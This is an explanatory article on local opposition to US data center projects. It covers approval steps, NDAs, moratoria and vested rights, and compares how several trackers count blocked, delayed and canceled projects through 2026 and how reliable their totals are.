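# Community opposition to data centers in the United States: what the counts of blocked and delayed projects show

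## How does a data center get approved in the United States?

A data center is a building or campus full of computers that store data or run software, including artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most large ones in the United States need local government approval, and residents in many places now urge their councils to refuse it. Two counts of blocked, delayed and canceled projects brought these disputes to national attention around the start of 2026. One is by Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, and the other is by Heatmap Pro, the data service of the climate news outlet Heatmap. Residents' influence over a project depends heavily on how far it has gone through the approval process when they hear of it.

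### Size, power and AI

Developers usually state the size of a data center in electric power rather than floor area. A megawatt (MW) is one million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. Industry analysts reserve the word "hyperscale" for sites with at least 5,000 servers, 10,000 square feet of space and a power draw above 100 MW, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). The same document puts the average American household's use at 10,566 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year, which allows a conversion:

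- 100 MW × 8,760 hours in a year = 876,000 megawatt-hours, or 876 million kWh
- 876 million kWh ÷ 10,566 kWh per household = about 83,000 households

The Congressional Research Service rounds this to 80,000. By the same calculation, 1 GW matches the electricity use of about 830,000 households. The calculation assumes that a site draws its full rated power every hour of the year, so one that runs below its rating uses less.

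AI has made data centers larger because of the chips it needs. A general-purpose server processor draws roughly 150 to 350 watts, while an advanced graphics processing unit, which developers use to train AI models, can draw up to 700. Training keeps these chips near their maximum power for long periods, and a large model needs many of them working together. Nearly all that electricity turns into heat, so cooling takes about 40% of a data center's power, and the computing equipment uses about half. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026) reports that data centers used about 4.7% of American electricity in 2024, and that a Department of Energy study projects 9.5% to 15.3% by 2030. It also notes that some analysts think such projections are too high.

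### A 300 MW campus from start to finish

A hypothetical developer wants to build a 300 MW data center campus on farmland just outside a small city. The campus would use as much electricity as about 249,000 households. The order of the steps below varies by place, and several usually happen at once.

The developer first looks for a large, flat site with access to power and good network connections. It may pay the owner for an option, a contract that lets it buy the land at an agreed price within a fixed period without requiring it to. At this stage, the developer needs only the landowner's agreement. Neighbors seldom hear about the deal, and those who look up the buyer may find a shell company. The Texas Tribune reports that technology giants have used such companies.

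Private talks with city or county officials follow. The developer commonly asks them to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to share information about the deal with the public. In Virginia, 25 of the 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center had an NDA, according to the AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals*. Secrecy can win the developer better terms on land and subsidies and let it play one location off against another, according to the Uptime Institute's *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026). Early secrecy is also fairly common for ordinary development, a Wisconsin Watch investigation carried by WPR noted. Deanna Noël of the consumer group Public Citizen objects to elected officials signing NDAs at all. She told Spotlight PA (2026) that an official who signs one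 becomes accountable to the corporation instead of the voters. Her objection is strongest where the people who sign will later vote on the project. The secrecy can last a long time. In Claremore, Oklahoma, city officials signed more than a year before the public announcement, The Frontier found.

Meanwhile, the developer asks the local electric utility for 300 MW. The city council normally has no vote on the request unless the city owns the utility. Utilities hold a monopoly in their territory and in return must serve the customers there, so they are more likely to make the developer wait a long time than to refuse. Some utilities cannot take on new data centers until they have more power plants or power lines, which Lawson and colleagues note typically take several years longer to build than a data center. State regulators approve the utility's rates, while a federal commission oversees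 wholesale power markets and interstate transmission. A developer can build its own power plant instead, but most prefer the grid. Residents may not learn of the request unless the utility needs public approval for new infrastructure.

The developer will probably also ask for a tax abatement, a reduction or waiver of taxes meant to attract a project. The body that levies the tax decides whether to grant it. Texas lets a local taxing unit exempt all or part of the increase in a property's value for up to ten years, according to *Before Breaking Ground*, a Federation of American Scientists guide for local governments. New Albany, Ohio, waived all property tax on one data center for 15 years, and in return the developer promised stormwater work, scholarships and cultural programs. Residents may first learn of a project from an item on a public agenda, but private talks can come before that.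 In Claremore, the city manager advised the developer to speak privately with members of the tax incentive district before holding a public meeting.

The developer next files a land-use application. The imaginary farmland lies outside the city, and its zoning does not allow a data center, so the developer asks for annexation and rezoning. Annexation brings the land inside the city limits and under the city's rules, and rezoning changes what an owner may build there. The city must publish notice before it holds a hearing, and this is the first formal notice to the public. Many residents first hear of the project at about this time, often after negotiations have begun. *In Louisiana, NDAs covered up a data center deal* (Hawkins, 2026) describes one town where the deal was nearly done when residents learned of it.

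The formal approval process can move fast. In St. Joseph, Missouri, a developer petitioned for annexation on April 3, 2026. The city published its notice on May 15 and held the hearing eleven days later, on May 26, according to the local station KQ2. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) reports a median notice of 12 days in the 15 counties where local news coverage gave the date of a coming meeting.

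At the public hearing, residents can object, support the plan or ask for conditions, but their comments are not binding. A planning commission typically reviews the application and makes a recommendation. The elected body (a city council, a county board or a group of township supervisors) then votes. It can reject the application, approve it, or approve it with limits, such as on noise and building placement. It may also negotiate a development agreement, a contract that sets out what the developer will pay for or provide. Under the Code of Virginia's *Siting of data centers; site assessment* (2026), a locality must require a site assessment before it approves a rezoning or special permit for a project of 100 MW or more.

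After the vote, staff make most of the remaining decisions. Local officials check the detailed plans and issue building permits. State environmental agencies may need to permit backup diesel generators or large water withdrawals. The federal government has little say over where data centers are built, and the American Planning Association notes that the 2025 federal order meant to speed up data center permitting does not override local zoning.

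Industry representatives told Virginia's legislative audit commission, JLARC, that one building usually takes 12 to 18 months to construct, with about 1,500 workers on site at the peak (*Data Centers in Virginia*, 2024). Once open, a typical 250,000-square-foot building employs about 50 people full time, roughly half of them contractors. A 300 MW campus would probably have several buildings, built in phases.

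### Building without a vote

The imaginary developer needed a discretionary vote, in which elected officials may reject even a complete and careful application. The process could have been much shorter if the land had already carried the right zoning. By-right development means building what the existing zoning already allows. If the project meets the written standards, staff approve it without a public hearing, and the council cannot refuse it because residents dislike it. Officials also cannot use the permit to attach new conditions, as the AI Now Institute's *Establish Conditional Use Permits* points out. The developer may still want a tax abatement, which would bring it before an elected body, but a by-right project that doesn't seek one can reach construction with very little public notice.

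Two other routes lie between rezoning and by-right approval. The zoning code permits a conditional use if the project meets stated conditions. A special exception lets a locality approve a use that the zoning does not normally permit, if it does not harm the surrounding area. Both usually involve a public hearing, according to the National League of Cities' *Community Strategies to Address Data Center Development and Operation* (2025). Some places combine routes. Fairfax County, Virginia, allows data centers by right in certain zones but requires special review above 80,000 square feet on industrial land, or 40,000 on commercial land.

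Many older zoning codes do not mention data centers, so someone has to decide which existing category fits. That technical ruling can determine whether the public gets a hearing. Harrisonburg, Virginia, avoided this uncertainty by ending by-right approval for data centers and requiring a special use permit, which the city council must approve.

### What a moratorium covers

A council that finds its rules out of date may adopt a moratorium, a temporary legal pause on accepting or approving new applications, while it studies the effects of data centers and writes permanent rules. A moratorium normally does not affect existing data centers or approved projects. Charlotte, North Carolina, for example, stopped taking applications in June 2026, but the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) states that the pause does not halt approved projects or rezonings that the council has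 already adopted. A council can also extend a moratorium, as Charlotte's did from the original 150 days to as late as October 2027.

A temporary building ban may not cover applications already under review. Independence, Missouri, exempted a project that a developer had already submitted, so the project residents were arguing about could go ahead under the old rules. Councils have a legal reason to grant such exemptions, because the Constitution requires compensation when a government takes private property, and courts decide case by case whether a temporary ban amounts to a taking. A short ban that exempts existing applications is safer in court, according to Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction*. It is also less useful to neighbors who want to stop a particular data center that is already under review.

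Local governments get the power to adopt a moratorium from their states, whose laws differ. New Hampshire, Oregon and Minnesota grant it by statute, and state law often limits a moratorium to one year. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2001 that the power to adopt zoning does not necessarily include the power to suspend it. Texas counties generally have no zoning authority, according to the law firm WilmerHale's alert *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*.

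### Why permits are hard to undo

At some point a developer gains a vested right, which allows it to finish the project under the rules in force at that time, even if the council later changes them. The timing varies by state. In some states, certain rights vest when the developer files a complete permit application. Others require an approval and substantial spending in good-faith reliance on it, according to the law firm Vorys' alert *As Governments Move to Pause Data Center Development*. North Carolina's courts take the second approach, requiring the owner to hold a valid approval for the specific site, reasonably rely on it, spend substantially, act in good faith, and stand to suffer harm if forced to comply with the new rules. Relying on the land's general zoning is not enough, according to the North Carolina General Assembly.

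This difference could decide whether the 300 MW campus gets built. Suppose the developer files a complete permit application on Monday and a newly hostile council adopts a moratorium on Tuesday. The moratorium may come too late in a state where rights vest on application, but it may still stop the project where the developer must first obtain a permit and spend money in reliance on it. A year later, if the developer has its permits and has laid foundations, it would have a strong claim in almost any state, and a council that tried to stop the work would risk a costly lawsuit. Residents could still press for better terms, but they would have lost most of their power to prevent the building.

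### Why officials have usually welcomed large projects

Two older theories of local politics explain why councils have so often wanted what developers offered. In *The City as a Growth Machine* (1976), the sociologist Harvey Molotch argued that a locality reflects the interests of a land-based elite, which profits when land is used more intensively. Its members compete with similar groups elsewhere to attract investment, and use government to help them. People who own or develop land get most of the gains, while a wider population bears the costs. Domhoff, who develops the same account, sees the main conflict in city politics as one between these growth coalitions and residents defending their neighborhoods.

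Paul Peterson's *City Limits* (1981) argues that a city has to compete for businesses and workers because it depends on taxing them and they can move elsewhere. By this argument, even officials with no ties to landowners have reason to court a large project. The revenue can be considerable. JLARC found that the industry supplied between less than 1% and 31% of local revenue in five Virginia localities with relatively mature data center markets.

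That competition gives force to a threat to build elsewhere. Suppose, with invented figures, that each year the campus would owe $20 million in property tax and cost its host county $2 million in public services. Either of two rival counties would come out ahead with any annual payment above $2 million. A developer that can credibly choose between them can therefore push the payment down toward $2 million, and NDAs help by keeping each county from learning what the other has offered. The threat need not be real, since research that Miklian cites found that governments have often paid incentives for location decisions that firms had already made.

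A developer's threat to leave weakens as the developer spends more on land, engineering and contracts for one site, and it works only if officials want the project. Molotch and Logan had already observed in *Tensions in the Growth Machine* that some localities were resisting the usual pursuit of growth as its drawbacks became clearer. Residents have particular reason to resist data centers, which bring few permanent jobs for a very large investment.

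## What did the two reports find, and did the rise continue?

Both trackers recorded a steep rise in 2025 that continued into early 2026. Their counts differ because Data Center Watch includes delayed projects, while Heatmap Pro counts only canceled ones. Data Center Watch's count fell in the second quarter of 2026 but was still more than double that of a year earlier.

### Twenty projects and $98 billion

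The best-known figure comes from Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 Update*, which covers late March to June 2025. In that period, 53 active groups in 17 states opposed 30 data center projects. Data Center Watch classed 20 projects as blocked or delayed, or 66% of the contested projects it was tracking. Developers had said these 20 projects would bring a combined $98 billion in investment, more than the tracker had recorded in the whole earlier period since 2023. Data Center Watch also counted 188 opposition groups nationwide. *Angry town halls nationwide find a new villain*, an Associated Press report (Levy, 2026), places the 20 projects in 11 states and attributes the blocks and delays to state-level pushback as well as local opposition.

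The 66% combines blocked projects with delayed ones. Egan, writing for the market research firm Industrial Info Resources, misread it to mean that opponents had blocked two of every three projects they protested. The figure also covers only projects that organized groups were already fighting, so it doesn't measure how often proposals in general are blocked or delayed.

The free summary does not separate the $98 billion into blocked and delayed projects, and it does not list the projects. Data Center Watch sold the full report for $2,500. The summary does mention major suspended projects in Minnesota and South Dakota, and links both to lawmakers' retreat from tax abatements. Some of the 20 projects may therefore have been blocked or delayed as much because of state legislatures as because of local opposition. Egan adds Indiana, Kentucky and Georgia to the affected states.

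The figure covered spring 2025, so it was also older than many readers probably realized. Data Center Watch announced the report in its *Briefing 11/14/2025*, four and a half months after the quarter ended. That quarter was still the tracker's latest reporting period when Levy's article appeared on January 3, 2026. Later that month, S&P Global cited the same figure as about $100 billion.

### What the totals are made of

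An earlier report, Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, shows much more clearly what goes into such a total because it describes every project. It covers roughly two years up to March 2025. It was out by May 2025, when Inside Climate News' *Report Highlights Community Pushback Stalling $64 Billion in Data Center Development Nationwide* called it recent.

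In this report a project counts as blocked if authorities definitively refuse it or the developer withdraws it in response to local opposition. It counts as delayed if something such as a lawsuit, a longer review or a temporary refusal has disrupted its original timetable, but the developer is still seeking approval. By these definitions, Data Center Watch found six blocked projects worth $18 billion and ten delayed projects worth $46 billion. Three of the delayed projects had no disclosed value, so the $46 billion excludes them.

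A few very large projects supplied most of the money:

- The developer Tract planned a $14 billion project in Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona, which accounts for almost four-fifths of the blocked value. Tract withdrew it in May 2024 after residents urged officials not to approve the rezoning.
- The $24.7 billion PW Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, makes up more than half of the delayed value. The county had approved its rezoning, but opponents were challenging it in at least three lawsuits.
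- A $12 billion project in Culpeper County, Virginia, stalled after the planning commission unanimously recommended against it and the applicant asked the county board to put off its decision.

Together these three come to $50.7 billion, or nearly 80% of the total. Virginia had nine of the 16 projects.

Developers can bring back a blocked project at a different site or a smaller size. In August 2024, three months after withdrawing its $14 billion project, Tract announced a similar one elsewhere in the Buckeye area, this time with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats a new proposal at a nearby location as a separate project, so it still counted the original $14 billion as blocked. In Henrico County, Virginia, the developer DC Blox withdrew a $500 million plan and returned three months later with a building about a third of the size, on a part of the property that needed no rezoning.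 The outcome in Peculiar, Missouri, looks more lasting because the city ended a $1.5 billion proposal by removing data centers from its zoning ordinance altogether.

The delays vary even more. In Santa Clara, California, the planning commission refused a permit in March 2024 and the city council granted it in August, so opposition delayed the project by about five months. Powhatan County, Virginia, approved a $3 billion campus by a vote of 3 to 2 in October 2024. Data Center Watch still listed it as delayed the following March, because the campus needed a new substation and power lines that opponents could contest. In King George County, also in Virginia, Amazon had approval and a tax abatement for a $6 billion project when voters elected a new board, which voted to renegotiate the deal.

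### Heatmap's count of cancellations

Heatmap published its analysis in mid-January 2026. Energy Central's *Local Pushback, Canceled Data Centers Surged in 2025* carried the main numbers on January 14. The fullest press account, Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*, gives two cancellations after local opposition in 2023, six in 2024 and at least 25 in 2025, including 21 in the second half of that year.

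The 25 projects would have used at least 4.7 GW, about as much electricity as 3.9 million households use, by the conversion in the previous section. That is an average of at least 188 MW per project, well above the 100 MW threshold for hyperscale sites.

Many more projects faced opposition without being canceled. Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash* reports that nearly 100 projects met at least some opposition in 2025. Gizmodo gives the exact figure as 99 of 770 planned projects, or about one in eight. Heatmap reported almost the same number in an earlier article and described its data as preliminary and "likely an undercount."

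Heatmap also estimated that about 40% of projects facing sustained local opposition are eventually canceled. That rate doesn't apply to all 99 projects, since some had met only mild resistance. It is consistent with Data Center Watch's 66%, which includes delays.

Most of the cancellations were in states served by PJM, which runs the electric grid across much of the Mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback*. These states include Virginia and Indiana. The largest clusters of opposition groups were also in the Midwest and Mid-Atlantic, S&P Global reported, using Data Center Watch's figures. Bryce Gustafson of the Citizens Action Coalition told Levy that more than a dozen projects had lost rezoning petitions in Indiana alone. Most canceled projects were in Republican-leaning states, particularly in counties that voted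 for Donald Trump in 2024.

Texas had no cancellations in 2025, despite being one of the busiest states for new proposals. This is probably partly because Texas counties generally lack zoning power, so a project outside city limits may never need a vote that residents could sway against it.

Part of the national rise must reflect the larger number of proposals. According to Gizmodo, the Heatmap researchers answer that cancellations quadrupled while data centers' electricity use grew by only about 22%. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because electricity use depends on data centers that are already running, and proposals may have grown much faster. The researchers also pointed to a national survey that showed public opinion turning against data centers.

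### The counts through 2026

The most recent edition from Data Center Watch, announced in *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026), covers the second quarter of 2026. The table shows its counts so far. The row for all of 2025 overlaps with the two rows above it, so the rows should not be added together.

| Period | Blocked or delayed projects | Announced value | Opposition groups |
|---|---|---|---|
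| About two years to March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion ($18 billion blocked, $46 billion delayed) | 142 in 24 states |
| Late March to June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | 188 |
| All of 2025 | at least 48 | at least $156 billion | 396 in 42 states |
| January to March 2026 | at least 75 | about $130 billion | 833 in 49 states |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | 843 in 49 states |

Heatmap's series is shorter and counts only cancellations:

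| Period | Canceled projects |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 |
| 2024 | 6 |
| 2025 | at least 25 |
| January to March 2026 | at least 20 |

Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 Update* gives two values for all of 2025, $152 billion in one place and "at least $156 billion" in another. Fortune (2026) attributes the higher figure, and the count of at least 48 projects, to Miquel Vila, the analyst who maintains the tracker.

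If the annual figure includes the 20 projects and $98 billion from the spring, only about 28 projects and $58 billion remain for the other three quarters of 2025 combined. The third and fourth quarters would then have averaged at most 14 projects and $29 billion each, well below the spring. Heatmap, however, found that cancellations were concentrated in the second half of that year. Both results can be right, because a project that opponents delayed in May and the developer abandoned in October could enter Data Center Watch's count in the spring and Heatmap's in the autumn. The $98 billion quarter was an early peak in Data Center Watch's series, and the count seems to have dropped before it jumped again.

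Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reports at least 75 blocked or delayed projects in the first three months of the year and describes this as roughly matching the whole of 2025. The number of projects exceeded the 48 recorded in 2025, while their announced value was about 83% of the 2025 total. In early 2026, Natelli Investments withdrew its annexation and rezoning applications for a 250 MW campus in Wake County, North Carolina. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) notes that the company blamed changes to the zoning ordinance, but that residents had also protested, petitioned and spoken at public meetings.

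Heatmap's count rose at the same time. In February, Uptime Intelligence's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) listed four cancellations so far that year and four more projects unlikely to go ahead, and suggested that 2026 could set a record. By the end of March, Heatmap had counted 20, according to Reason's *Expect the Data Center Backlash To Get Worse* (2026). That was double the previous quarterly record, set in the last three months of 2025, and four-fifths of the total for all of 2025. Fortune puts the number at more than 20.

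The number of opposition groups more than doubled in the same three months, from 396 to 833. Vila told Rogelberg that state and national advocacy had grown along with grassroots organizations, and that data centers had become part of general political debate in the United States. Developers were also moving beyond established markets such as Northern Virginia into rural areas, where residents had little experience of projects this large. In some places, people organized in response to rumors, before a developer had filed anything.

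The count then fell in the second quarter of 2026, when Data Center Watch found 45 blocked or delayed projects worth $68 billion, as TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports. That was 40% fewer projects and 48% less announced value than in the first quarter. The number of opposition groups rose by only ten, to 843, and Hawaii was the only state without one. The 45 projects still made up more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter. This share is not comparable with the 66% from a year earlier, which covered only projects that groups were protesting.

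The number of blocked or delayed projects more than doubled, from 20 in the second quarter of 2025 to 45 in the second quarter of 2026, while their announced value fell by about 30%, from $98 billion to $68 billion. The average fell from $4.9 billion per project to about $1.5 billion. Either opponents were holding up many smaller projects, or more of the projects had no disclosed value and so added to the count but not to the total value. The number of projects is probably the better guide to how widespread the disputes are, because a single campus the size of the PW Digital Gateway can change a quarter's total value by $25 billion.

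Even with the lower second quarter, the first half of 2026 totaled 120 projects and $198 billion, compared with 48 projects and $156 billion in all of 2025. The 2026 totals assume that no project was counted in both quarters, but a project with a long delay could well have been.

One lower quarter is weak evidence that opposition has peaked. The first quarter may have been unusually high because many state legislatures were in session, which Data Center Watch named as a source of uncertainty for developers. A later fall could also have a cause other than residents losing interest. The tracker's September briefing describes local governments that restrict data centers before anyone applies to build one. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium in August without having received a proposal. If such a restriction leads a developer to look elsewhere before announcing a project, neither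 tracker will have a project to count.

Another tracker's figures suggest that disputes were still stopping projects at a high rate in the summer. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the climate company Relae counted 16 cancellations due to community opposition in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives an estimate of $64 billion for the planned investment halted that quarter. The total in Data Center Watch's first report was also $64 billion, but this is a coincidence, as that total covered about two years and consisted mostly of delays.

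## How were the projects counted, and how reliable are the totals?

The project counts are more reliable than the dollar totals. For 2025, Data Center Watch and Heatmap Pro have similar counts if delays are excluded. A few giant proposals dominate the dollar totals, which also add up the amounts developers announced rather than actual losses.

### How each tracker builds its count

Data Center Watch's first total, $64 billion, comes from a free report that explains its method. Its researchers searched local media, government filings, petitions, social media and official statements, covering the 28 states where Amazon, Google, Meta or Microsoft had projects of more than 50 MW in planning or development. Data Center Watch used large language models alongside human analysts, according to the engineering consultancy Exponent (2025). These models can search far more local sources than a small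 team could read, but they can also misread a story or record one project twice, and the free report gives no error rate.

The "delayed" category is broad. In Fort Worth, Texas, the city council approved the zoning for a $750 million campus in September 2024. Data Center Watch still listed the project as delayed six months later, because the developer needed approval for its site plan and opponents had promised to intervene over water rules. Almost any large project has steps like these ahead of it, so listing one as delayed for these reasons is partly a prediction that it will be held up.

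Later editions are harder to check. Data Center Watch put the project-level data for the second half of 2025 in a 36-page analysis, priced on request, and did the same for the first quarter of 2026. The free summaries don't repeat the definitions, so an outsider cannot confirm that Data Center Watch used the same rules to count the 16 projects in the first report and the 75 in early 2026.

Heatmap has published less about its method. According to its article *Data Centers Are the New NIMBY Battleground*, Heatmap began tracking contested projects in spring 2025 and looks for projects that local organizers, citizens' groups or environmental organizations are actively fighting. The canceled projects are a subset of these. The project data is in Heatmap Pro, its commercial service. Public accounts of the count do not explain how large a part opposition must have played in a cancellation, or how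 the count treats a canceled project that returns.

Carbon Direct, a company that advises businesses on cutting and removing carbon emissions, has the most explicit test. Gutierrez (2026), in *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers*, the company's white paper, included a project only if it met three conditions:

- It had at least 100 MW of announced load, or its developer had described it as serving AI.
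- Opposition had directly produced a refusal, a political reversal or a stall. Projects that failed for other reasons, such as trouble with a grid connection, did not qualify.
- Enough public documents existed to show what had happened.

This gave a count of 46 projects in 20 states between January 2024 and mid-May 2026. The figures for the third quarter of 2026 come from Relae, formerly Carbon Direct.

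The market research firm Industrial Info Resources has the broadest count, which apparently includes projects canceled or suspended for any cause. Egan (2026) reported in *Data Center Opposition Growing Across States* that the firm's database held 186 such projects worth $97.7 billion, about 132 marked as canceled and 54 as on hold. All were due to start construction between 2025 and 2027. By July, the totals had risen to 353 projects and about $205 billion, Egan (2026) reported in *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan*. The two totals can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because the July figures cover projects due to start between 2026 and 2030.

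| Tracker | What it counts | Period | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed amid local opposition | 2025 | at least 48 | at least $156 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | Canceled after local opposition | 2025 | at least 25 | no dollar total; at least 4.7 GW |
| Carbon Direct | Large or AI projects canceled or stalled by opposition | January 2024 to mid-May 2026 | 46 | $137–172 billion |
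| Relae (formerly Carbon Direct) | Stopped by opposition | July to September 2026 | 16 | about $64 billion |
| Industrial Info Resources, April 2026 | Canceled or on hold, any cause | Construction due to start 2025–2027 | 186 | $97.7 billion |
| Industrial Info Resources, July 2026 | Canceled or on hold, any cause | Construction due to start 2026–2030 | 353 | about $205 billion |

### Why the counts differ

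The best comparison between the two main trackers uses only projects that stopped. Data Center Watch counted one in 2023, five in 2024 and 31 in 2025, while Heatmap counted two, six and at least 25. The Data Center Watch figures for 2023 and 2024 come from the dates of the six blocked projects in its first report. Its 2025 figure comes from Egan's breakdown of 48 projects into 31 canceled and 17 delayed. The two trackers may not have counted the same projects, but their counts rose at about the same time and by about the same amount.

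Data Center Watch's totals look much larger than Carbon Direct's. From January 2024 to March 2026, Data Center Watch recorded 138 blocked or delayed projects (15 in 2024, 48 in 2025 and 75 in early 2026), with announced values totaling about $350 billion. Carbon Direct found a third as many projects, with less than half the total value, over a slightly longer period. Carbon Direct's size threshold and stricter test of causation explain some of the gap. Carbon Direct also does not claim to have found every case, and Data Center Watch may have counted some projects in more than one period.

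The count for Texas depends almost entirely on the definition used. Heatmap found no projects there that were canceled in 2025 after local opposition. Carbon Direct lists five, but it covers a longer period and includes stalled projects. One of the five is a $1.5 billion project in San Marcos that the city council finally refused in February 2026. Industrial Info Resources, which counts projects whether or not they faced opposition, lists 12 as canceled and two as on hold.

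The dollar figures from Industrial Info Resources are harder to reconcile with the others. The firm counts projects stopped for any reason, while Data Center Watch counts only those stopped amid opposition, so the firm's total should be higher. Yet its April total is $97.7 billion, well below the $156 billion that Data Center Watch gives for 2025 alone. Its average is about $525 million per project, against more than $3 billion for Data Center Watch. The firm's limit on construction dates leaves out some projects. The firm may also list the buildings or phases of a campus separately, or value projects more cautiously. The two organizations do not measure value in the same way, so subtracting one total from the other would not give the share due to opposition.

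### How much rests on "quadrupled"

Heatmap counted 25 cancellations in 2025, 4.2 times the six it counted in 2024. Chance alone is a poor explanation for the increase, because if each of the 31 cancellations had been equally likely to fall in either year, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times.

Missed cases are a more serious problem, because the starting number is so small. If Heatmap overlooked four cancellations in 2024, the true figure was ten and the rise was 2.5-fold. Heatmap is also more likely to have missed cases in 2024 than in 2025, because it began tracking contested projects only in spring 2025 and probably reconstructed the earlier years. Data Center Watch also counted some projects retrospectively, since its first report covers about two years but its researchers did the work between May 2024 and March 2025.

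News coverage grew in the meantime. Gutierrez says Heatmap's study of contested projects analyzed the press record, and Data Center Watch also relies on local media and social media. A withdrawal that got two paragraphs in a county newspaper in 2023 might have drawn television crews in 2025. Data Center Watch may also have expanded its search to more states. It searched 28 for its first report and was finding opposition groups in 49 by early 2026.

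Better coverage could explain part of the rise but is unlikely to explain all of it. If there had been no increase, Heatmap would have missed 19 of 25 cancellations in 2024. That many would be hard to miss, because most of the projects are very large and some drew enough objectors to fill high school gymnasiums. It is safe to say that cancellations rose several-fold from a low base, but the exact multiple is uncertain.

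### How a few giants make a total

Data Center Watch's dollar totals are unstable. Dividing them by the number of projects gives an average of $4.9 billion per project in the second quarter of 2025, about $2.1 billion over the rest of that year and $1.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

The first report, which shows every value, suggests that a few very large projects inflated its average, so the typical project probably did not shrink by almost two-thirds in under a year. The report's 13 projects with a stated value average about $5 billion, but the median is $1.3 billion, the value of a withdrawn project in Chesterton, Indiana. The three largest raise the average so much that only four of the 13 exceed it.

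A similar pattern would explain the spring 2025 figures. If, for illustration, two of the 20 projects were each as large as the $24.7 billion PW Digital Gateway in Virginia, they would account for half of the $98 billion, and the other 18 would average $2.7 billion. Outsiders can't tell whether this is close to the truth without the project list. Removing the largest projects would barely change the quarter's count but might greatly reduce its dollar total.

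Undisclosed values, however, such as those of three projects in the first report, make the totals too low. Data Center Watch describes its 2025 total as the sum of "publicly disclosed values," so it is a minimum for the projects on its list. According to Carbon Direct's *Why AI data centers are being blocked*, 11 of its 46 projects also have no public figure. If those 11 matched the average of the other 35, they would add more than $50 billion. That is probably too much, since developers tend to advertise their largest investments.

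### What an announced value measures

An announced value is the amount a developer says will be invested if it builds everything it has proposed. The sum may cover several phases over many years, and the developer may still lack financing, a tenant or electric power when it announces the figure. The developer also has a reason to name a high figure, because a large investment helps persuade a council.

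When a council refuses a project, the developer loses the profit it expected and what it has already spent on land options, engineering and lawyers. It can spend the rest of the money elsewhere. For example, if Tract builds its replacement project near Buckeye, Arizona, the country will have lost little or no investment, but the blocked total will still include the original project's $14 billion.

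The gap can be wider still for delayed projects. Opponents delayed a project in Santa Clara, California, for five months, and Data Center Watch counted it at $79 million. That is what the developer, GI Partners, paid for the property, so it excludes the cost of the data center itself. It is also much more than the cost of the delay. At an assumed financing cost of 10% a year, holding a $79 million property for five months costs about $3.3 million, plus any income lost by opening later.

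Other entries record different kinds of value. Gutierrez lists Amazon's project in Warrenton, Virginia, at $39 million, the cost of the land alone, while Data Center Watch treats its investment as undisclosed. Carbon Direct's case table lists a campus in Pittsylvania County, Virginia, at $8.85 billion and mentions a 3,500 MW gas plant, so some of that money may have been for the plant. Some of Carbon Direct's other values are midpoints of a range or rule-based estimates from a project's size. This is one reason to prefer its range of $137 billion to $172 billion over the "more than $170 billion" in its headlines.

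### Did opposition stop the projects?

Data Center Watch says only that projects were blocked or delayed "amid" local opposition, though many readers assume that opposition caused the outcome. In its first report, it warns that blaming opposition alone is an oversimplification, because regulation, infrastructure, power supply, incentives and the wider market also affect each project.

Tract's withdrawal is an important example because of the project's size. Data Center Watch attributes it to residents who pressed the authorities not to approve the rezoning. According to Gutierrez, however, the project never reached a public hearing and drew almost no public testimony. Professional planners in two neighboring cities wrote formal letters against it, citing building heights, views and conflict with their land-use plans. Residents were organizing too, but Gutierrez classes the case as a veto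 by government staff. In both accounts, local resistance stopped the project.

Exponent erred in the other direction by stating that local groups had not opposed several of the large projects that Data Center Watch listed as blocked. As evidence, it quoted the rule for developers that return with a new proposal nearby, but that rule covers how to classify the new proposal, not who opposed the original. Data Center Watch's entries for all six blocked projects describe objections from residents.

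The project outcomes Carbon Direct recorded give a rough idea of how strong the evidence is. Public decisions clearly stopped ten projects. Local bodies formally refused seven, and local zoning bans on data centers ended the other three. In the largest group, developers withdrew 20 projects before a vote, and outsiders have to infer why. Another 14 had only stalled, although the white paper's summary describes the whole $170 billion as canceled.

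Developers that withdraw often have more than one problem. Egan reports that Industrial Info Resources does not attribute all the cancellations in its database solely to public opposition. The firm also cites shortages of turbines and other electrical equipment, rising chip prices, and competitors that pull out after another company wins a local project. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) also lists power constraints and equipment shortages alongside community opposition. A developer without a power supply or a tenant has little reason to persist through a hostile hearing, and if it withdraws, residents may appear to have stopped the project.

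Opposition can also get too little credit for stopping a project. Fortune reports that a developer in Wake County, North Carolina, blamed zoning changes, but residents had protested over water, air quality and costs. If such protests help bring about a zoning change, both the developer's explanation and the residents' are true. Opposition made the difference only if the project would have gone ahead without it, and none of these trackers publishes an estimate of that.

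### Projects that come back

A company can withdraw a project as a tactic, so that it can file again sooner than it could after a refusal. Google withdrew its project in Franklin Township, Indiana, minutes before a decisive council vote in September 2025. According to Gutierrez, this let the company file again after three months, while a refusal would have forced it to wait a year. A tracker that recorded the project as canceled that day would be correct, but the entry could become outdated if Google filed again.

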